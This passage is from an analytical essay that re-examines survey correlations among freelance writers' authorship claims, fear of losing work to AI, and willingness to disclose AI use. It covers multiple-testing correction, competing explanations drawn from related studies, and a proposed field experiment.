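
In the appendix, Ivanova and colleagues add that writers who see themselves as collaborators fall in between, but they give no numbers. If they mean the respondents who chose shared authorship in question 60, there were at most about 40 of them. For a group of 40, the margin of error on a share near 64% is about 15 points either way, which covers both 55% and 73%, so the group could easily fall in the middle by chance.

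### Could the links be due to chance?

Taken one at a time, the correlations look solid. The usual test for a correlation among *N* people calculates

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and converts *t* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two answers were unrelated. For −0.19 among 301 people, *t* is −3.35 and the p-value is about 0.0009. For −0.17 it is about 0.003, and for 0.15 about 0.009. Researchers usually accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05, and all three pass easily.

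The Toloka form had 64 questions, and the 59 closed ones give 1,711 pairs of answers to test. Even if all the answers were unrelated, about 86 pairs would have a p-value below 0.05. About 16 would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.15, about five at least as strong as 0.17, and one or two at least as strong as 0.19. Someone who searched all the pairs and reported the interesting ones could therefore find three correlations like these by chance.

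A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values of all the tests from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With *m* tests, the limit for the p-value in place *k* is

$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The researcher finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit and accepts that result and every one ranked above it. Under standard conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to at most 5%.

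With three tests, the limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and all three correlations easily remain significant. The limits shrink as more tests are added. If the other tests find nothing, all three correlations remain significant among up to about 16 tests. Beyond that, only the two correlations with authorship do, then only −0.19, and after about 54 tests none do. Strong results in other tests help because p-values are ranked from smallest to largest, and the limit is higher further down the ranking. Among all 1,711 pairs, the correlation of −0.19 would remain significant if at least 31 others had smaller p-values, which is plausible in a survey where many questions are similar.

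How to interpret the results therefore depends on which tests the researchers corrected for, and their explanation is confusing. In the latest version of the paper, Ivanova and colleagues state that they corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but also that a preliminary analysis found no interpretable pairwise correlations after correction. Both statements can be true if the preliminary analysis covered the whole questionnaire and the later one covered a few chosen pairs. "No interpretable" correlations could also mean that some survived correction but were too trivial to report, such as one between using chatbots often and paying for them.

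If the researchers planned from the start to compare authorship, threat and disclosure, correcting for three tests is appropriate and the results are fairly convincing. If they chose these pairs after looking through the others, that correction is too lenient. The choice doesn't look arbitrary, because these are central themes of the last part of the questionnaire. The signs of the correlations also fit together, since writers who claim less authorship tend to fear losing work more and disclose AI use more. This adds only a little support, because the signs of three random correlations would fit together half the time.

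The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on the coding of question 60 and whether the links hold among the 220 chatbot users alone. Ruling out chance would take a new group of writers, because any accident in this sample would also affect a reanalysis of it. For now, the links are probably real but weak, and the −0.19 link is the best supported.

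### What could explain the pattern

Four explanations fit at least part of the pattern, but they lead to different predictions, especially about whether writers who fear losing work should be more or less willing to disclose their use of AI.

| | Authorship and disclosure | Authorship and threat | Threat and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool needs no disclosure | negative | negative | weakly positive |
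| Writers protect their standing | negative | no clear prediction | negative |
| Threatened writers want AI work marked | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | positive |
| One attitude to AI drives all the answers | negative | negative | positive |
| Toloka survey | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.15 |

#### A tool needs no disclosure

Many freelancers may not disclose that they use ChatGPT because they consider it a tool, like a word processor, and people don't normally report their tools. Seeing it as a tool also supports their claim to be the author of the text. It makes AI less frightening too, if a tool can't do the job without someone to use it.

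The best evidence for this comes from Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*. They interviewed 41 freelancers about disclosure, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. The freelancers offered many kinds of service, not only writing. In the interviews, 16 people said they disclosed AI use only if the client asked, which was the most common practice. Five preferred to be open from the start, and only three said they wouldn't disclose it at all. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought raising the subject was unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing with a boss which software to use for email.

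Nearly two thirds of the freelancers also believed that clients could usually recognise AI use just by looking at the work. A freelancer who assumes the client already knows doesn't think she is hiding anything, and she may take the client's silence for consent. The clients were much less sure, and rated their confidence in spotting AI at 3.1 out of 5 on average.

But some writers who see AI as a tool still disclose that they use it. Nine of the 41 told clients, and reassured them that the AI had only a supporting role, like a calculator or a spell-checker.

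If the tool view, as measured by question 60, were the only thing connecting threat with disclosure, the correlation between threat and disclosure should be the product of their correlations with the tool view, −0.17 × −0.19, or about 0.03. The actual correlation is 0.15, so either something else also connects them, or question 60 is a poor measure of who really regards AI as a tool. The second possibility is serious because the answer mixes a claim about tools with claims about ownership and authorship.

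Writers can also sincerely misjudge how much AI contributed to their work. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* suggests self-serving bias as one reason why writers see less need for disclosure than readers do. People tend to credit good results to their own ability, so a freelancer who is pleased with an article may underestimate what the chatbot did. She would then claim authorship and see nothing to disclose, even if she had no general view about whether using tools affects authorship.

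#### Writers protect their standing

Perhaps writers who claim authorship don't disclose their AI use because they could lose the credit and commissions that come with being known as the author. Experiments have found that people rate a text lower when AI use is disclosed. Fang and Lee cite earlier research in which people hid their AI use because they expected readers to judge them for it.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found the same worry in a small survey from August 2026. They asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't, and 64 people described at least one. Most were heavy AI users from the researchers' professional networks, so they aren't a sample of writers. Some feared others would think they hadn't done any work. One was pleased with how AI had clarified their thinking but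 would be careful about saying so: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

That respondent felt proud but kept quiet about using AI because of other people. Another wanted to disclose it to avoid "taking way more credit than I deserve". Wei and colleagues conclude that willingness to disclose often has little to do with how much people feel the work is theirs, and depends more on the norms around them. This could be one reason the link on Toloka is so weak. A single yes-or-no answer can't reflect much of what a writer thinks about authorship if she tells a colleague but not a client.

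The main problem for this explanation is that writers on Toloka who felt more threatened were more willing to disclose. They should be less willing, because a writer who fears for her job has the most to lose from a client's disapproval. The explanation could still hold if the threatened writers who said yes mostly don't use chatbots, and so have nothing to disclose. But it would then explain little about writers who do use them.

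Hwang and colleagues also showed 100 new freelancers, including writers, real client policies that ranged from banning AI to allowing full automation. The freelancers were more willing to disclose their AI use under policies that encouraged it. The researchers think encouragement reduces the stigma. That would support the idea that freelancers are protecting their standing when they decide whether to disclose, since a client's approval of AI doesn't make disclosure more necessary.

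The figures are less clear than this summary suggests. The four policies that allowed AI scored between 1.37 and 1.65 points higher than the ban, but differed much less from each other. A freelancer who obeys a ban has no AI use to disclose, so the ban's low score partly reflects obedience. Some freelancers did reason that disclosing AI use after breaking a ban would only confirm their misconduct. But the question was also about what the client required, and freelancers may have inferred that a client who writes a policy wants to be told about AI use. Many of them were wrong. Most clients who allowed AI for certain tasks thought disclosure unnecessary, while about half the freelancers expected to have to volunteer it under such a policy.

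#### Threatened writers want AI work marked

Writers who fear AI could favour disclosure as protection. If buyers can't tell AI text from human text, they have no reason to pay more for human text. A label lets them tell the difference, and if they value AI text less, it helps writers who work without AI. Writers who feel more threatened stand to gain more from labelling. This is the only explanation whose central prediction is a link between fear of AI and support for disclosure.

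Self-interest is a good reason for writers to support a general disclosure rule but a poor reason to disclose their own AI use, which was the subject of question 62. Suppose a freelancer uses ChatGPT for half her articles. A rule requiring everyone to label AI text might make her other articles more valuable. But if only she labels it, she lowers the price of her own work without affecting her competitors'. She therefore has a reason to vote for the rule and keep quiet until it passes. She might still disclose before then, but out of principle rather than self-interest.

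For a nonuser, saying yes costs nothing and may express support for openness in general. The correlation could therefore come mainly from the 81 respondents who don't use chatbots. But they would have to show a very strong link to produce it alone. Users and nonusers on Toloka felt equally threatened, so a difference between the groups can't have created the correlation. If users showed no link at all and the answers were about equally spread in both groups, the correlation among nonusers would have to be around

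$$\frac{0.15}{81/301} \approx 0.56$$

This is far stronger than anything else Ivanova and colleagues found about these attitudes. More likely, the link also exists among users, who have some other reason for it.

The Gotham survey supports this explanation only indirectly. Nonusers were both the most pessimistic about opportunities and the most in favor of labels, as the explanation predicts. But people who dislike AI for any reason might give both answers without seeing a link between them. A much better test would be whether the pessimists within each class of user were also the ones who wanted labels, which Bernoff doesn't report.

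#### One attitude drives all the answers

Writers who dislike AI may be reluctant to claim authorship of text it helped write, expect it to harm their profession, and want everyone to know where it was used. These views would then go together because they come from the same attitude, not because any one of them causes the others.

Even a moderate influence from this attitude could produce all three Toloka results by itself. The attitude would only need to correlate at −0.46 with claiming authorship, 0.37 with feeling threatened and 0.41 with willingness to disclose. Multiplying any two of these figures gives the correlation between the two answers, so threat and disclosure would correlate at 0.37 × 0.41 ≈ 0.15. Many sets of three correlations allow such a solution, so the fit isn't evidence that the attitude exists.

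Bernoff's results make it plausible that writers have a general attitude of this kind. He scored respondents' AI use based on how often they used AI, how many tools they used, and the number and frequency of tasks they did with it. Scores could range from 0 to 76 and averaged 11. He also scored their attitudes, adding points for positive views and subtracting points for negative views and concerns. The average was −13.5, and only 13% scored above zero. The two scores had a correlation of 0.7, so each accounts for about half the variance in the other.

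The 0.7 correlation is much stronger than any of the three on Toloka, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Bernoff combined many answers into each score, which reduces the effect of careless or ambiguous ones. The Toloka correlations use single questions, so noise lowers them more. If only half the variance in each of two Toloka answers reflected real differences between writers and the rest were noise, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as 0.19. The Gotham sample also probably attracted many enthusiasts and opponents, which raises the correlation. And 27% of respondents were at or near the bottom of the use scale, so part of the 0.7 comes from the contrast between people who use AI and people who don't.

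The Gotham survey also shows how a third factor, such as how much writers use AI, can link threat with disclosure. Pessimism about opportunities and support for labels both increase from advanced users to nonusers. Even if the two were unrelated within each of Bernoff's four classes, the differences between classes would create a correlation of about 0.11 between expecting fewer opportunities and wanting labels on AI-aided content, and about 0.09 for AI-generated content. Both are close to the 0.15 on Toloka, and neither requires any writer to want labels because she feels threatened.

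However, Bernoff didn't measure authorship, so his survey can't test the two correlations that involve it. He also asked about labelling and career prospects, and probably counted the answers in the attitude score. If he did, the score partly measures writers' views on labels and jobs, so it can't be treated as an independent cause of them. We also can't tell from a correlation of 0.7 whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or a good opinion leads them to use it.

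The Toloka results are evidence against the idea that liking AI leads writers to claim authorship and feel safe in their jobs. Chatbot users there thought better of AI progress than nonusers did, but Ivanova and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in how often they claimed authorship or felt safe.

Writers' beliefs about what AI can do may explain the correlations better. A freelancer who thinks ChatGPT writes nearly as well as she does has reason to give it more credit, to fear it, and to think clients should know when it wrote their articles. One who finds its drafts useless until she has rewritten them has reason to call it a tool, feel safe, and see nothing worth disclosing. Writers can hold such beliefs whether or not they like AI or use it. This would also explain why the tool view seems to go with all three answers. It's a guess, but researchers could easily test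 it by asking writers to rate a chatbot's unedited draft in their own field and checking whether the correlations disappear among writers who give similar ratings.

Honesty may also explain part of the pattern. In the vignette experiment by Fang, Wen and Lee, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 8.5 times as high for each extra point on a scale of how much participants valued transparency and honesty. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and it isn't very surprising, because valuing transparency is close to believing in disclosure. But an honest writer might be both more willing to disclose and more hesitant to claim full authorship, which would produce the correlation of −0.19. There is no obvious reason why an honest writer would also feel more threatened. The same is true of respondents who only wanted to look honest to the company paying them.

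### Is disclosure strategic?

Ivanova and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that disclosure is "strategic". A strategic writer discloses only when she expects it to do her more good than harm. The correlations fit this interpretation, but they fit several other motives equally well. A writer who thinks tools need no mention gives the same answers as one who is guarding her reputation, and question 62 didn't cover reasons.

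The survey also collected all the answers at one time, so it can't show which attitude came first. Fear of losing work might make writers more willing to disclose AI use. But disclosure might also lead to fear, for example if a freelancer told a client she had used ChatGPT and then lost the next commission. If she still believed in being open, her answers would add to the correlation between threat and willingness to disclose.

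A further problem is that the Toloka form recorded intentions, and respondents risked nothing by saying yes. Evidence of a strategy would have to come from what people do when something is at stake. In the interviews by Hwang and colleagues, competition made freelancers less willing to disclose. They worried about falling behind, and one feared losing jobs to people overseas who charged half the rate. Many used AI without saying so in order to finish more jobs. Writers who feel threatened may therefore be more willing to disclose in principle but less likely to do so in practice, which would reverse the correlation.

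On Toloka, 64% of respondents said they would disclose using AI. Among the 41 freelancers interviewed in the other study, 93% would disclose it under some circumstances, even if only when the client asked, but just 12% preferred to be open from the start. Many of the Toloka respondents who said yes may have meant only that they wouldn't lie if the client asked.

Some freelancers do act strategically. One told Hwang and colleagues that it's "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" because the benefits of using AI outweighed the risks. Freelancers in the study generally thought they were unlikely to come across one of the few clients who strongly opposed AI. The nine who presented AI as a supporting tool protected their reputations by disclosing it, and could still claim authorship. If many writers on Toloka did the same, strategic behaviour would have weakened the negative link between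 authorship and disclosure.

An experiment could separate these motives. Researchers could post identical writing jobs on a freelance platform, stating in half of them that the client is happy for writers to use AI and not mentioning AI in the rest. They would record which writers mention AI when they deliver the work, then ask all of them about authorship, AI use and their reasons. If writers who claim authorship leave AI unmentioned to protect their standing, more of them should mention it when the client welcomes it. The client's attitude should make little difference if they simply see nothing to report.
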